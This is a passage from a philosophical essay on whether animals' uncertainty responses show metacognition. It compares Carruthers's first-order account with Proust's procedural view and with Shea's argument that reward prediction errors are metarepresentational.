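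Carruthers can reply by distinguishing control from aboutness. In the quoted passage, the gatekeeper compares the strengths of two plans. The mechanism as described doesn't have to assess whether a plan can produce a correct response, which is a richer task. A device that blocks both plans whenever their strengths differ by less than 0.1 can work without representing either plan as unreliable. It is second-order in the architectural sense, like the volume control in a radio.

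The difficulty with this reply is that the gatekeeper must contain some signal that varies with the gap between the plans. On some theories of content, a signal represents something if it reliably varies with that thing and guides behaviour accordingly, so a defender of such a theory could say that the gatekeeper represents how close the animal's own plans are. Carruthers needs a reason to deny this. The difference between control and aboutness does not give him one, because the dispute is over what makes a signal about something. The later versions partly avoid the problem by relying on feelings about actions. Comstock (2019), in *What Do We Need to Know to Know that Animals are Conscious*, also opposes identifying metacognition with the gatekeeping mechanism, though for his own purposes.

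Couchman and colleagues also object that Carruthers relied on the oldest experiments, and that in later ones monkeys' skipping followed their own view of the task rather than the stimuli or rewards. This counts heavily against explanations based on conditioning, but less against Carruthers, who can say that the monkey's view of the task consists of its own beliefs about the boxes, held with varying strength.

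Couchman and colleagues also argue that if first-order states are enough for opting out, animals without metacognition should be able to do it. In the studies they cite, capuchins and pigeons made little use of the uncertainty response, although they learn first-order tasks well. Carruthers attributes this in capuchins to their tolerance of risk. The capuchins' behaviour later changed when they had six options, which supports him, but Couchman and colleagues wrote before that result.

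### Do the states need to belong together?

Comstock and Bauer agree with Carruthers that the opt-out experiments do not show metacognition, but they object that a list of beliefs and desires does not explain why any particular animal hesitates. Suppose one monkey has the beliefs and desires that favour pressing "dense", and a second monkey has those that count against it. Every state on Carruthers's list exists, but neither monkey is in conflict, so neither hesitates. The explanation works only if a single animal has the states at the same time and can use them together, a condition Comstock and Bauer call Unity.

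Comstock and Bauer add a stranger case to show that the Unity condition matters. Researchers have connected the brains of three monkeys through computers so that the animals jointly moved a virtual arm. If the states on the list were spread across three such monkeys, an explanation without Unity would let us attribute the resulting conflict to a fourth mind with no brain of its own, which Comstock and Bauer find absurd.

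Comstock and Bauer expect critics to reply that Unity is too obvious to mention, like the requirement that the animal be alive. Carruthers could say this and add that the version he developed with Ritchie already satisfies Unity. A monkey that rehearses an action in working memory brings together its expectations and its evaluation of them, and Carruthers holds that the brain broadcasts the contents of working memory to many other systems. He could still claim that the process is first-order, because Unity requires the animal to have joint access to its states, and Comstock and Bauer say explicitly that this access does not make the animal aware of them.

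### The comparison with people

*Uncertainty Monitoring and Metacognition by Animals* stresses that human and animal results are alike, and this likeness is also the basis of an objection. It seems natural to explain both in the same way, and the explanation people give for their own skipping appears to be metacognitive.

Carruthers and Williams accept the parity but question the explanation of the human behaviour. People constantly interpret behaviour, including their own, in terms of mental states. Asked why they skipped, they will correctly say they were uncertain, but they may have worked this out afterwards. Even if they were aware of their uncertainty when they chose, the uncertainty could have caused the choice without the awareness contributing. Carruthers and Williams cite Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson's (1977) finding that people are poor at identifying which of their thoughts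 and feelings caused their actions.

If this is right, the similarity between the species supports a first-order explanation for both. People who decide without reasoning in words often imagine each option and react to its likely outcome, and monkeys may do the same. The argument weakens the evidence from people's reports but does not show that the reports are wrong. To show that, Carruthers and Williams need evidence that opting out and judging one's confidence depend on different abilities. Nicholson and colleagues found almost no correlation between performance on the two tasks. Carruthers and Williams admit that people might still have two separate forms of metacognition, one for each task, but see little reason to think so.

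They also argue from evolution. People's judgements about their own cognition are only weakly accurate, develop late in childhood and vary between cultures. If monkeys had an innate ability to monitor their thinking, natural selection should have greatly improved it in humans, who depend heavily on learning from one another. People read other minds earlier and more accurately, so Carruthers thinks human metacognition is this mindreading ability applied to oneself.

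One could reply that exact arithmetic also develops late and needs teaching, yet no one concludes that animals have no sense of number. Carruthers and Williams answer that exact arithmetic is only a few thousand years old, so selection has had little time to act on it, whereas humans have always depended on learning. This answers the point about arithmetic, but the evolutionary argument still has a weakness, because it relies on explicit judgements to measure human metacognition. If opting out is metacognitive, people may already be good at the ability they share with monkeys, and their poor explicit judgements would be little evidence of how good they are at it.

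Couchman and colleagues propose the opposite order of evolution. They ask how the first mindreading animal could have attributed wanting to another animal if it did not understand its own wants. Carruthers can reply that the animal would have had wants without representing them, and that a concept of wanting could have been useful for predicting what others would do.

### The 2022 revision

In 2022 Carruthers and Williams divided metacognition into two forms. *Model-based metacognition* uses at least a simplified model of one's own mind. A person who thinks "I have probably forgotten, because I saw the list a week ago" draws on a rough understanding of how memory works. *Model-free metacognition* represents one's own mental states or processes without such a model.

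They continued to deny that the usual animal tests reveal the model-based kind, even in a simple form. The tests appear to share no resources with people's explicit judgements about their own minds, as one would expect if opting out were first-order. They also rejected two candidates for model-free metacognition. By the reasoning of 2019, such a candidate must represent something in the animal's own mind, and responding to a mental state or controlling one is not enough. Carruthers had applied a similarly strict standard in 2021, when he criticised proposals by the philosopher Nicholas Shea, who has argued that some error signals in the brain represent other representations.

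But Carruthers and Williams accepted two other candidates. One consists of curiosity, interest and the signals that arise when a memory search fails. On the 2019 account, ignorance could trigger curiosity but was not part of what curiosity represented. In 2022, they held that these states include a representation with the content *unknown*. Whether something is unknown depends on the animal as well as the world, since one monkey may know where food is hidden when another doesn't. An animal can represent something as unknown without a concept of knowledge or any idea of how knowledge works.

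This concession makes the earlier treatment of memory tests somewhat harder to defend. On the new view, a monkey that searches its memory for a picture and finds nothing would have a signal with the content *unknown*. Carruthers could still say that the monkey declines the test because it lacks an image and not because of that signal, but he could no longer say that nothing metacognitive happens in the monkey.

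The other accepted case is mental effort. Many animals can decide whether to concentrate on a task, and Carruthers and Williams argue that these decisions depend on a signal that represents how heavily the animal is using its executive resources. The signal is an *analog magnitude*, meaning it rises and falls with the quantity it represents. The animal weighs this effort against the expected benefit.

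The same task can take more effort when an animal is tired or doing something else at the same time. A sceptic might claim that the effort signal represents the task's difficulty, which would make it first-order, but that is unlikely if the signal rises in those conditions. The fog example allows no such test of a network's visual precision, because the errors and the visibility change together.

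## Proust: monitoring without metarepresentation

Joëlle Proust agrees with Carruthers that a monkey can opt out at the right moments without representing its own mental states, and that feelings guide the choice. They disagree about where the feelings come from. In the account Carruthers developed with Ritchie, the monkey feels bad about a key press that probably won't bring food. In Proust's account, the monkey feels uncertain because its own visual processing is slow or unsteady, so it is monitoring its own cognitive activity, even if it has no idea that it has a mind.

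In a National Humanities Center forum (2011), Carruthers agreed that people manage some of their thinking using cues, such as how fluently they process something or how long they have studied it. He accepted that these cues are fairly reliable signs of a cognitive process but denied that they have metacognitive content. In his view, metacognition begins only when the mindreading faculty interprets a cue and the person judges, for example, that she is confident. Proust also denies that the cues are thoughts about thoughts, so their dispute about metacognition in humans is largely about the word "metacognition".

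The dispute about animals is also factual. In The Brains Blog's *How does metacognition work?*, Proust objects that Carruthers and Ritchie explain animal metacognition entirely as the control of appetite and leave out any process whose function is to predict whether a perception or memory will be correct.

Proust (2019), in *From Comparative Studies to Interdisciplinary Research on Metacognition*, defines metacognition as a set of abilities for controlling and monitoring one's own cognitive activity, meaning activity with an informational goal, such as trying to remember a picture or to tell whether a box is dense. In her book *The Philosophy of Metacognition*, she defines it as the capacities through which one cognitive subsystem "is evaluated or represented by another". The "or" allows one subsystem to evaluate another without representing it, whereas Carruthers counts only representation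 as metacognition.

### The arguments of 2003 and 2007

Proust (2003), in *Does metacognition necessarily involve metarepresentation?*, argued that metacognition requires only *process-reflexivity*, in which a system built for a particular task monitors its own internal feedback using quantitative cues. It requires neither metarepresentation nor any state that refers to itself. She also rejected the view that metacognition parallels theory of mind, the ability to attribute mental states.

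Suppose a woman is trying to recall an actor's name. Her search keeps producing fragments that don't fit together, and this poor progress eventually makes her give up. The search has affected whether it continues, but nothing in this process has to refer to the search. Process-reflexivity is therefore much weaker than self-representation, and finding it in a network would not be enough to count the network as conscious on a self-representational theory.

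Proust added that a species with a theory of mind can redescribe such an episode in mental terms. The woman can say "I've forgotten his name", which is a metarepresentation, but she may have stopped searching before she had that thought. Carruthers and Williams explain people's reports about opting out in much the same way.

By 2007 Proust had a longer list of differences. She found that metacognition has three properties that metarepresentation lacks: causal contiguity, epistemic transparency and procedural reflexivity. Causal contiguity is, roughly, a direct causal link between the monitoring and the activity. The woman's sense that the name is close comes from her own current search, but she could believe that her brother has forgotten the name when neither of them is searching for it. Epistemic transparency means, again roughly, that her own position shows up in the search itself, while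 she would have to work out her brother's from evidence. Procedural reflexivity is the feedback loop.

Two further properties belong only to metarepresentation. One is open-ended recursion, as in "he thinks that I think that he has forgotten". The other is *inferential promiscuity*, meaning that a thought can combine with almost any other to yield a conclusion. If the woman believes that her memory for names is getting worse, she might conclude that she should keep a diary or see a doctor. A feeling that the name is close, by contrast, mainly affects whether she keeps searching.

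This list is a good argument that monitoring a search differs from thinking about it with concepts. It is a weaker argument against the possibility, which Carruthers and Williams allow, that an animal represents its own processes without concepts, because such a representation would probably also lack recursion and promiscuity, as seeing a shade of red does.

Proust argues separately against that possibility, in a passage from the book that Nagel (2014) quotes in *The Meanings of Metacognition*. If feelings of ease represented particular kinds of mental state, people would apply each feeling only to the right kind. But they apply ease indiscriminately, for instance when they take the ease of reading a text now as a sign that they will remember it later, which it often isn't. Nagel replies that even if the feeling has no fixed meaning, it may still guide people only when they take it to be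 about one of their own mental states.

### Predicting success from the vehicle

Proust thinks brains evaluate their own processing in much the way a teacher might judge a pupil's answer without reading it. If the page is full of crossings-out, the teacher might guess that the answer is wrong. That guess depends on the *vehicle*, the thing that carries the content, and not on the content.

On The Brains Blog, Proust compares three explanations of how people can feel that they know a name they can't yet retrieve. They might inspect the content of their memory directly, or infer it from their sensations and background beliefs, as Carruthers holds. Proust defends a third explanation, in which people have no access to the content and their brains use features of the search to predict whether it will succeed. She cites the psychologist Asher Koriat's finding that incorrect fragments can produce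 as strong a feeling of knowing as correct ones. That finding is hard to explain if people are inspecting the stored answer.

Psychologists had already proposed several such features, including how much partial information comes to mind, how much effort the search takes and how familiar the question seems. Proust adds the latency (how long the activity takes to begin), intensity and coherence of neural activity, based on recordings of single neurons in rats making perceptual decisions. Firing rates are higher when the rat is performing at chance, and persistent incoherence predicts failure.

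The brain has to learn how well each of these cues predicts success. Suppose a monkey is right 90% of the time when its processing settles quickly and 55% of the time when it settles slowly. Over many trials, slow settling can come to predict a higher risk of failure for any box, including one the monkey has never seen. Proust thinks this learning can use internal feedback as well as food and time-outs. In a model she cites, the brain keeps a running average of how confidence and outcomes have gone together, and compares the current level of confidence with it. If the average is 0.6 and the current level is 0.8, the difference of +0.2 is a *confidence prediction error*, which can act as a teaching signal when no reward arrives.

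The tree network's settling rate could serve as a vehicle cue. Its estimate approaches the resting point at a rate proportional to the sum of the two precisions, which is 4 on the clear day and 1.5 in fog. A device that timed the settling could therefore detect the difference without any information about the distance to the tree, but it would need to learn how to use that difference. Because the prior lay far to one side of the boundary in the earlier example, the network's decision was more likely to be correct in fog, where it settles more slowly. A device that always treated slow settling as a sign of error would get this case wrong.

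Latency is also a cue that others can observe, which makes it a doubtful sign of inner monitoring. Nagel cites the psychologist Nate Kornell, who points out that people's judgements of certainty may rest on public cues such as response time and wavering between options. *Submetacognition*, a 2026 conference abstract, goes further, arguing that tracking one's own behaviour is enough to explain flexible action in animals and people. On this view, a monkey that notices its hand moving back and forth between two keys needs no access to its own processing. Proust replies that human studies have traced the latency signal to neural activity, and that the person experiences its effect privately, as a feeling. This answers the objection for people, but for a monkey, an experimenter has to show that the animal can opt out before it has made any movement it could observe.

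In *Unwitting Self-Awareness?*, the philosopher Peter Langland-Hassan makes a different objection to the idea of vehicle cues. Proust holds that metacognitive feelings represent neural properties of the vehicle and not the content of the state they evaluate. Langland-Hassan points out that her model is computational, so the same computation could run in something other than neurons. It would then be a mistake to think that its later stages represent neural properties. Proust could answer that latency and coherence are not specifically neural, since a computer program can also be slow to settle, but that they are still features of the processing and not of its content. That answer keeps her distinction, but it also makes it natural to describe the feelings as representing a process of one's own, which is what Carruthers and Williams mean by model-free metacognition.

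### From cues to feelings

The cues are unconscious, and Proust thinks they affect decisions by producing feelings. She takes this from Koriat's *cross-over principle*, which says that unconscious processes generate a conscious feeling that then influences the person's decisions. An early version came from the psychologist Robert Zajonc, who found that repeated exposure to something makes it quicker to process and more pleasant. He suggested that a mechanism compares properties of the processing with a threshold and produces a good or bad feeling as a result.

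Proust argues that feelings suit this role because they vary in strength and are pleasant or unpleasant, so they can push a decision more or less strongly in either direction. A monkey also has to weigh its chance of being right against the size of the reward and the length of a time-out, and feelings could put all of these on one scale. Proust concludes that monkeys and chimpanzees probably have conscious feelings of uncertainty, because they combine uncertainty with reward and their brains resemble human brains in the relevant areas.

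The common-currency argument supports a single scale better than it supports consciousness. A pocket calculator can also combine a probability with two payoffs, by computing 3p − 2. In the discussion below her blog post, Proust called the question of why such feelings are conscious "this difficult issue" and said she was still working on it. She also reported the neuroscientist Chris Frith's view that monitoring leads to conscious feelings only when they have a further social use, such as telling someone how sure one is. If Frith is right, animals that don't communicate their confidence might monitor without feeling anything.

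Nagel accepts that people have metacognitive feelings but doubts that these feelings guide anyone who lacks concepts of mental states. Her main evidence is an experiment by Norbert Schwarz and colleagues, who asked people to recall either six or twelve occasions on which they had been assertive. Most people find six easy and twelve hard. Those asked for twelve then rated themselves as *less* assertive than those asked for six, apparently because they took the difficulty as a sign that they had few examples. In a further experiment, the effect disappeared when people listened to music that they believed made recall harder. They still had trouble recalling examples, but they no longer took the difficulty as information about themselves.

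Nagel also describes a study by Christian Unkelbach. People normally judge trivia statements as truer when high-contrast lettering makes them easy to read. After a short training period in which the high-contrast statements were false, people began to treat ease as a sign of falsity. They did the same with statements that felt easy only because they had seen them before, so they had learned about ease in general, not just about lettering.

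The music experiment fits Nagel's view well, because people discounted the feeling once they had another explanation for it. The training study fits Proust's view at least as well, because feedback changed what ease predicted and participants did not report being aware that contrast affected their judgements. Both experiments asked for explicit judgements, about truth or about one's own character, so they do not show how a feeling might guide a simpler choice such as skipping a trial. Nagel also suggests that animals have few mental actions to choose between, which makes it less clear what such feelings would do for them.

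### Calibration, resolution and the decision criterion

Psychologists who explain opting out by ordinary reinforcement learning have complained that the metacognitive explanation doesn't specify how animals learn to opt out. Proust thinks the complaint is fair and answers it by describing three things an animal has to learn.

*Calibration* is how closely the animal's average confidence matches its overall chance of success at a type of task. If a monkey gets 75% of the boxes right, its average confidence should be 0.75. *Resolution* is how much more confident the monkey is on the trials it gets right than on those it gets wrong. The *decision criterion* is the level of confidence below which the monkey skips a trial, and it depends on the payoffs.

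A monkey can be perfectly calibrated and have no resolution. Suppose it is right 95% of the time on half the boxes and 55% of the time on the other half, and its confidence is 0.75 on every box. Its confidence matches its average accuracy, but it can't tell which boxes to skip. With the values used earlier (1 for food, −2 for a time-out and 0 for skipping), the criterion for answering is 2/3, so this monkey answers every time and averages 0.25 per trial. A monkey with good resolution has a confidence of 0.95 on the first half and 0.55 on the second, so it skips the second half and averages 0.425 per trial.

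If the experimenter then shortens the time-out so that its penalty is only 1, the criterion falls to 1/2, and the second monkey should answer every box. Its confidence in each box stays the same. Proust cites a similar result in people. When the payoffs changed, they changed which memory questions they would attempt, but their relative confidence in the questions stayed the same.

Reward learning about stimuli partly determines the decision criterion and contributes nothing else. An animal can learn that skipping is worthwhile when a box looks like level 13, but it can't use this to estimate its general ability or to distinguish two trials with the same box. Proust cites rats whose willingness to wait for a reward differed between correct and incorrect choices about the same smell. A fixed value attached to each smell would not produce that difference.

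This is a strong argument against explanations based purely on stimulus value, but Carruthers's explanation isn't of that kind. In his account, the monkey's belief that the box is dense can vary in strength between trials, even for the same box, because perception is noisy. His account can therefore explain resolution without monitoring. To distinguish the two accounts, an experiment would have to show that the animal's confidence depends on a learned relationship between its processing and its success, not just on the strength of its belief. A monkey that became overconfident after an eye injury, then corrected its confidence as errors accumulated, would be learning something about its own reliability. Carruthers might still describe this as learning how often presses of the "dense" key succeed.

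Proust raises a related problem for Carruthers's theory of curiosity. She asks whether an animal whose curiosity is triggered by a gap in information measures the size of the gap, and against what standard. The animal might only register that it doesn't know, or it might compare its level of uncertainty with a threshold. She thinks that once Carruthers fills in these details, his questioning attitude may turn out to be a case of procedural metacognition. His 2022 revision moved partly in that direction. In one respect it went further than Proust does, because it gave curiosity a representation with the content *unknown*, whereas she attributes no metarepresentation to the feelings that guide an animal's search.

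### The charge of triviality

Carruthers objects to Proust that prediction and feedback occur throughout the brain. When someone reaches for a cup, her motor system predicts where her hand should be, compares the prediction with the feedback and corrects the movement. If monitoring by prediction is enough for implicit metacognition, then the motor system is metacognitive, and so are the systems that combine the senses and generate emotions. Carruthers says one can use the word that way, but it "completely trivializes the notion" (quoted in Proust).

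Proust replies that her definition imposes two conditions that these systems don't meet. The activity must have an informational goal, which rules out most movement. Someone at the edge of a stream usually wonders whether she can jump it, not whether she knows enough about it to jump. The control must also belong to the whole agent. In metacognition, unconscious cues produce feelings, which the agent can act on or disregard. By contrast, Proust describes the feedback that weights the senses by the quality of their information as "altogether subpersonal", meaning that it happens in parts of the agent and the agent doesn't control it.

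Combining the senses in this way is a standard case of precision weighting. The formula for the tree applies if a reading from a second sense replaces the prior. If vision has a precision of 3 and hearing 1, vision gets three quarters of the weight. In fog, vision's precision drops to 0.5 and it gets one third. The person doesn't decide to trust her eyes less, and she can't refuse to. So the basic form of precision weighting, in which a number multiplies an error and nothing else happens, is not metacognition by Proust's definition.

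Nagel reaches the same verdict for a different reason. People weight each sense almost perfectly by its current precision, relying more on touch and hearing as darkness falls. In a model Nagel cites, this happens without a separate monitor that reads the amount of error in each sense. When the image is noisy, activity spreads over a wider range of visual neurons, and this spread automatically reduces the effect of vision on the combined estimate. The definition in Proust's book requires a second subsystem that evaluates the first, and the model has none. Any feelings of difficulty in the dark are a side effect and play no part in the reweighting.

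Nagel's reason depends on how a particular system computes precision, so it would not apply to a network with separate machinery for estimating precision. Proust's reason would apply to that network too, as long as the estimates don't give rise to feelings that an agent can use. However, excluding precision weighting from metacognition doesn't make it first-order. "Subpersonal" describes whose control a process is under, and "first-order" describes what its states are about, so a precision estimate could be about the network's own errors and still be subpersonal.

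Proust's earlier defence used a different criterion. When a novelist asked her on The Brains Blog whether squinting was metacognitive, she said it was, even when the person doesn't notice she is doing it, because its goal is to get better information. The reflex that narrows the pupil in bright light is not metacognitive, because its function is to protect the eye. On this account, whether a process is metacognitive depends on its function and not on whether anyone feels anything. But weighting the senses by their reliability also seems to have the function of getting better information, so it would count as metacognitive too. Proust needs the later condition about the whole agent to exclude it, and that condition fits badly with unnoticed squinting.

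The same exchange bears on the fog example. The novelist pointed out that seeing darkness makes people slow down or turn on a light, so it already adjusts their behaviour to how well they can see. He asked what evidence could show whether such a state concerns the quality of one's vision or of the light. Proust answered that a person can learn to switch on a light when it is dark without estimating her chance of misperceiving. She thought neuroscientists should in principle be able to find out which procedure a brain is using, since otherwise a brain would have no way to determine whether to recalibrate its confidence or conclude that the world has changed. This suggests testing whether a system responds differently to a foggy day and a dirty lens. A system that did would have some way of separating the two causes, whereas a single precision value can fall by the same amount in both cases.

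### Is it self-awareness?

Langland-Hassan is sympathetic to Proust but doubts she has shown that the animals have any awareness of their own minds. He starts from Josef Perner's challenge that a monkey that opts out might be judging the trial difficult rather than judging itself uncertain. The difficulty depends partly on the monkey, but the judgment can still be about the trial, just as "this room is hot" is about the room even though whether it feels hot depends partly on the person in it.

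Proust's model allows this reading. One mechanism accumulates evidence for each answer until the evidence for one of them reaches a threshold. A second mechanism adjusts the threshold according to past successes and failures. Proust describes the threshold as a level of confidence. Langland-Hassan points out that one could equally call it a level of difficulty, that of the hardest question still worth answering. Both mechanisms would then be about the task.

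Perner's comparison also weakens the argument about mental effort, because a signal's dependence on the subject's state is some evidence, but not proof, that the signal is about the subject. Carruthers and Williams count the effort signal as metacognitive, and a signal that rises when the animal is tired does seem to track more than the task. But a person with a fever may find a room cold when nobody else does, and her feeling could still represent the room, though inaccurately.

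Proust could try to settle the matter by claiming that metacognitive feelings represent the animal's mental states without concepts. She rejects that claim, and Langland-Hassan thinks it would count too much as metacognitive anyway. If representing a process in order to control it were enough for metacognition, then swatting a fly would be metacognitive, because the brain predicts and corrects its own movements. But without the claim, Proust needs another reason to call the feelings metacognitive.

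Langland-Hassan himself suggests that judging difficulty is a component of self-knowledge. The philosopher Gareth Evans observed that a person can find out whether she believes it is raining by considering whether it is raining. But she can't learn from any fact about the weather in San Francisco that she has no opinion about it. Langland-Hassan proposes that she learns this by trying the question, finding it very hard and following the rule "if the question is very difficult, believe that you do not know the answer". An animal that opts out carries out the first half of this procedure but lacks the second, which would require the concept of not knowing.

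On this proposal, the opt-out tests are first-order but still relevant to metacognition. Proust would have to give up her sharp division between procedural and conceptual metacognition, and she has called the self-knowledge gained through such routines shallow. Langland-Hassan asks what deeper self-knowledge would allow an animal to do. She thinks it enables one to resist impulses and reject what conflicts with one's values, but he thinks first-order states could explain both. A strong enough competing desire can hold back an impulse, and beliefs can change as the evidence for competing commitments changes.

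### Feelings as expected error reduction

Proust explains what sets off a metacognitive feeling but doesn't derive her explanation from a general theory of the brain. Fernández Velasco and Loev (2024), in *Metacognitive Feelings*, try to derive one from predictive processing, the theory that the brain works by predicting its input and reducing prediction errors. They propose that how good or bad a metacognitive feeling is corresponds to the *expected rate of prediction-error reduction*. A mental process feels good when the brain expects the errors in it to fall, and bad when it expects them to grow.

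They demonstrate this with the sentence "The haystack was important because the cloth ripped." Most readers find it confusing until they see the word "parachute". Then they understand it at once, and the confusion gives way to a pleasant feeling of understanding. According to the theory, the sentence produces errors that the reader doesn't expect to resolve, and the hint removes most of them in one step.

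The brain cannot directly observe how its errors will develop, so it predicts this from cues. According to Fernández Velasco and Loev, these include properties of the stimulus, how errors are currently changing, and bodily changes such as a faster heartbeat. The resulting feeling influences what the person does next. Someone asked for the capital of Nepal may feel that she knows it, which makes her more likely to keep searching or to picture a map of the region. If the search drags on, the expected rate of error reduction falls and the good feeling fades, perhaps into the frustration of having a word on the tip of her tongue. The feeling also fades if she remembers Kathmandu, because no errors remain to be reduced.

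Proust has a similar idea. According to *The Extension of the Indicator-Function of Feelings*, a commentary on her work, she holds that a feeling becomes good when progress towards a goal is faster than expected and bad when it is slower. The two proposals differ when a search goes quickly but exactly as expected. Proust's formula predicts no positive feeling in this case. On Fernández Velasco and Loev's proposal, the search should feel good because the expected rate is above zero, although they also stress changes in how easily processing goes.

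The expected rate is a different quantity from precision. Suppose one process has errors of 10, 8, 6 and 4, and another has errors of 1, −1, 1 and −1. By the learning rule given earlier, the first has a precision of 1/54, or about 0.02, and the second has a precision of 1. But only the process with the lower precision is making progress, because its errors shrink by 2 at each step while the other's stay the same size. The rate can also be negative, when errors grow, whereas precision is always positive.

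Precision affects how quickly a system reduces its errors, so Fernández Velasco and Loev say that a system with expectations about precision implicitly has expectations about the rate of error reduction. But that rate also depends on how far the estimate still has to move. When the tree network has settled on 14.5 metres, its precisions are still 3 and 1, but its errors are no longer shrinking.

They also face a version of the triviality problem, since on their theory every emotion reflects predictions about error. They accept that all feelings and attention are metacognitive in this broad sense. A feeling is metacognitive in their narrower sense only if it concerns the cognitive domain, which they tentatively describe as the brain's attempt to predict itself. Precision weighting alone would be metacognitive only in the broad sense.

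The cited evidence supports some parts of the theory better than others. In one experiment, a vibration under the seat, too faint for people to notice, made them more likely to say they had seen an item before, whether or not they had. In another, disgusting images that people did not consciously see changed their confidence in judgements about motion. These results suggest that bodily states influence metacognitive feelings, which a theory based only on processing speed would not predict. The results don't show that the pleasantness of a feeling corresponds to an expected rate. A better test would be to give people two tasks with equally noisy evidence but different rates of progress, and ask them whether the faster one feels better.

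A basic predictive coding network reduces its errors but does not predict how quickly they will fall. To have a counterpart of these feelings, it would also need an estimate of its own progress that influenced whether it kept working on the problem or turned to something else.

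## The case that precision and error signals represent the system's own states

It is natural to describe a precision estimate as a representation of the system's own representations, although Proust and Carruthers both give reasons for keeping precision weighting out of metacognition. The philosopher Andy Clark comes close to this description when he writes that precision estimation has "a kind of meta-representational feel", because we are in effect estimating how uncertain our own representations of the world are.

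Clark commits himself to very little here. With "a kind of" and "feel" he reports an impression, and he offers no theory of content to support it. He then turns to how precision changes the influence of some groups of neurons on others. His main example is a baseball fielder running to catch a high ball. She only has to run so that the ball seems to move at a constant speed through her visual field, without working out where it will land. High precision on the errors that matter for this task lets them guide her running, while other errors have almost no effect. The explanation works whether or not the precision estimates are about her representations. Carruthers and Williams (2019) would call this controlling a process without representing it.

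Clark's reason is also compatible with a first-order reading. If someone represents a tree as between 10 and 16 metres away, the width of that range measures her uncertainty, but the range is still about the tree. Showing that a system represents its own uncertainty requires an account of what makes a signal about one thing rather than another.

### Shea's argument about reward

The philosopher Nicholas Shea argues in *Reward prediction error signals are meta-representational* (2012) that some signals in the brain are about the content of other representations, even in animals that have no concept of a representation. His argument concerns reward prediction errors rather than precision estimates.

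His argument starts from a simple model of learning. An animal stores an expected reward for each action and tends to choose the actions with the highest expectations. After acting, it compares the reward r with the expectation V and moves the expectation part of the way towards the reward:

δ = r − V

new V = V + αδ

Here δ is the reward prediction error and α is the learning rate. Suppose a rat expects 4 drops of juice from a lever and gets 6. The error is +2, and with a learning rate of 0.1 the expectation rises to 4.2. With 3 drops, the error would have been −1 and the expectation would have fallen to 3.9.

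Computer scientists developed learning rules of this type without making claims about animals. Wolfram Schultz and colleagues then found a matching signal in monkeys. They recorded midbrain dopamine neurons in a monkey that had learned that a light or sound preceded juice by about a second. The neurons fired more when the cue appeared and did not respond to the juice that followed. They also fired more when juice arrived without a cue. When the cue appeared but no juice followed, their firing dropped below normal at the time the juice was due. The neurons were responding to the difference between what the monkey received and what it expected, since neurons that signalled reward or pleasure would have responded to every delivery.

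Under Shea's fairly strict test, a state is a metarepresentation if what would make it correct, or what would satisfy it, involves the content of another representation. *Reward Prediction Error Signals are Meta-Representational* (2014), a blog post named after his paper, quotes the test and illustrates it with a price tag. Someone who notices that the price is lower than last week's represents something about the tag's content, which meets the test. Noticing that the tag came from a dot-matrix printer does not meet it, because that represents something about the tag but not about its content. A feeling that represented only how slowly a memory search was going would also fail, because slowness is a property of the vehicle.

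According to Shea, the reward error meets the condition in two ways. It indicates that the stored expectation differs from the reward just received, and by how much. It also has an imperative content, which is to revise the expectation up or down in proportion to that difference.

He brings in the expectation because the amount of juice alone doesn't determine the error. A rat that expects 4 drops and gets 6 has an error of +2, and so does a rat that expects 8 and gets 10. A rat that expects 6 and gets 6 has an error of zero. An error of +2 therefore doesn't correspond to any particular amount of juice. The first two rats have the same error because each gets 2 drops more than it expects.

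### Can the reward error be about juice alone?

Shea discusses deflationary readings, including in relation to Proust and Carruthers on metacognitive feelings. The most obvious deflationary reading relies on the fact that expectations tend to match average rewards. An error of +2 might then mean that this press delivered two more drops of juice than the lever usually delivers, which is a fact about the lever and the juice rather than the system's own states.

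The two readings differ over whether the error signal is true when the expectation is wrong. Suppose the lever always pays 6 drops but an inexperienced rat expects 4, so the error is +2. The deflationary content is false because the payment was exactly average, while Shea's content is true because the payment exceeded the expectation by 2. The signal also functions correctly, since it moves the expectation towards 6. On the deflationary reading, however, it would be wrong until the rat had learned to expect 6.

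A critic could amend the content to "more reward than this lever has given in the past". This works better, because the learning rule makes the expectation a weighted average of past rewards once the effect of its starting value has faded. But suppose a brain injury lowers a rat's stored expectation from 6 to 4, although the lever has always given 6. The next press produces an error of +2, which starts to repair the expectation. The reward was no larger than past ones, so the amended content is false, while Shea's is still true. The critic could reply that the signal evolved in animals whose expectations did reflect their past, so an injured rat is no guide to the signal's content. That reply is possible, but it treats the signal as mistaken in a case where the signal corrects a wrong expectation.

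Carruthers's treatment of feelings suggests another deflationary reading of the reward error. He holds that a monkey's bad feeling is about pressing a key, and the reward error might likewise just make pressing the lever seem better. This is a good description of the *result* of the error, a stored value that has risen from 4 to 4.2. Shea can agree that the stored value is first-order, because his claim is about the signal that changes it.

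Proust would be more likely to deny that the signal reports anything. In her book, she compares metacognitive feelings with traffic lights, which control cars without describing them. A reward error might likewise adjust a stored value without describing anything. The comparison is less convincing for a signal whose size matters. If the gap is 1 drop and the signal is +2, the expectation moves twice as far as it should for that learning rate. The signal can therefore be too large or too small, and it is natural to call such a signal inaccurate.

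Cruise control has a similar signal, which varies with the gap between the chosen speed and the actual one and can also be too large. If the setting counts as a representation of a speed, Shea's condition seems to make the signal a metarepresentation, and some people will reject the condition for that reason. They could say that error signals are internal adjustments, not representations. But Carruthers can't easily say this, because he and Williams accepted that a signal of mental effort represents something in the animal's mind. He and Williams would have to explain why a signal that varies with effort and guides decisions is a representation, while one that varies with an error and guides learning is not.

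Shea describes a middle position in a later paper on the metacognition of inference. He holds that procedural metacognition, the kind Proust defends, is "more than merely first order" but is not intellectual reflection. This resembles the model-free metacognition that Carruthers and Williams allow, although they disagree with him about which signals qualify.

### From reward to prediction errors

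Pain and Mann (2024), in *Teleosemantics, Structural Resemblance and Predictive Processing*, extend Shea's argument from reward prediction errors to the prediction errors of a predictive coding hierarchy. They use teleosemantics, a theory on which a signal's content depends on how it helps its receiver do what evolution or learning has selected it to do. A lower level sends an error upwards, and the higher level uses it to revise its estimates. If the error correctly indicates how far off the prediction was, the revision leads to better predictions. Pain and Mann conclude that the error is about the content of the prediction.

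Pain and Mann note two differences from Shea's case. First, neuroscientists have found reward errors in the brain, but Pain and Mann do not regard it as settled that the brain contains predictive hierarchies. They claim that if it does, the errors in those hierarchies have this content. Second, Shea's model stores a single number for each action, and the error is about that number. A predictive hierarchy contains models of how things in the world cause one another, and Pain and Mann take the error to be about a model's prediction, not about the model.

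One objection to their view is that if a model needs error signals to be accurate, metarepresentations seem to come before the first-order representations they are about. Pain and Mann answer that a model's content and its accuracy have different sources. A model represents the world because its structure resembles the world's. This resemblance may be rough at first and come from innate expectations, and error signals then improve it. Similarly, a rough map of a coast already represents that coast before surveyors correct it.

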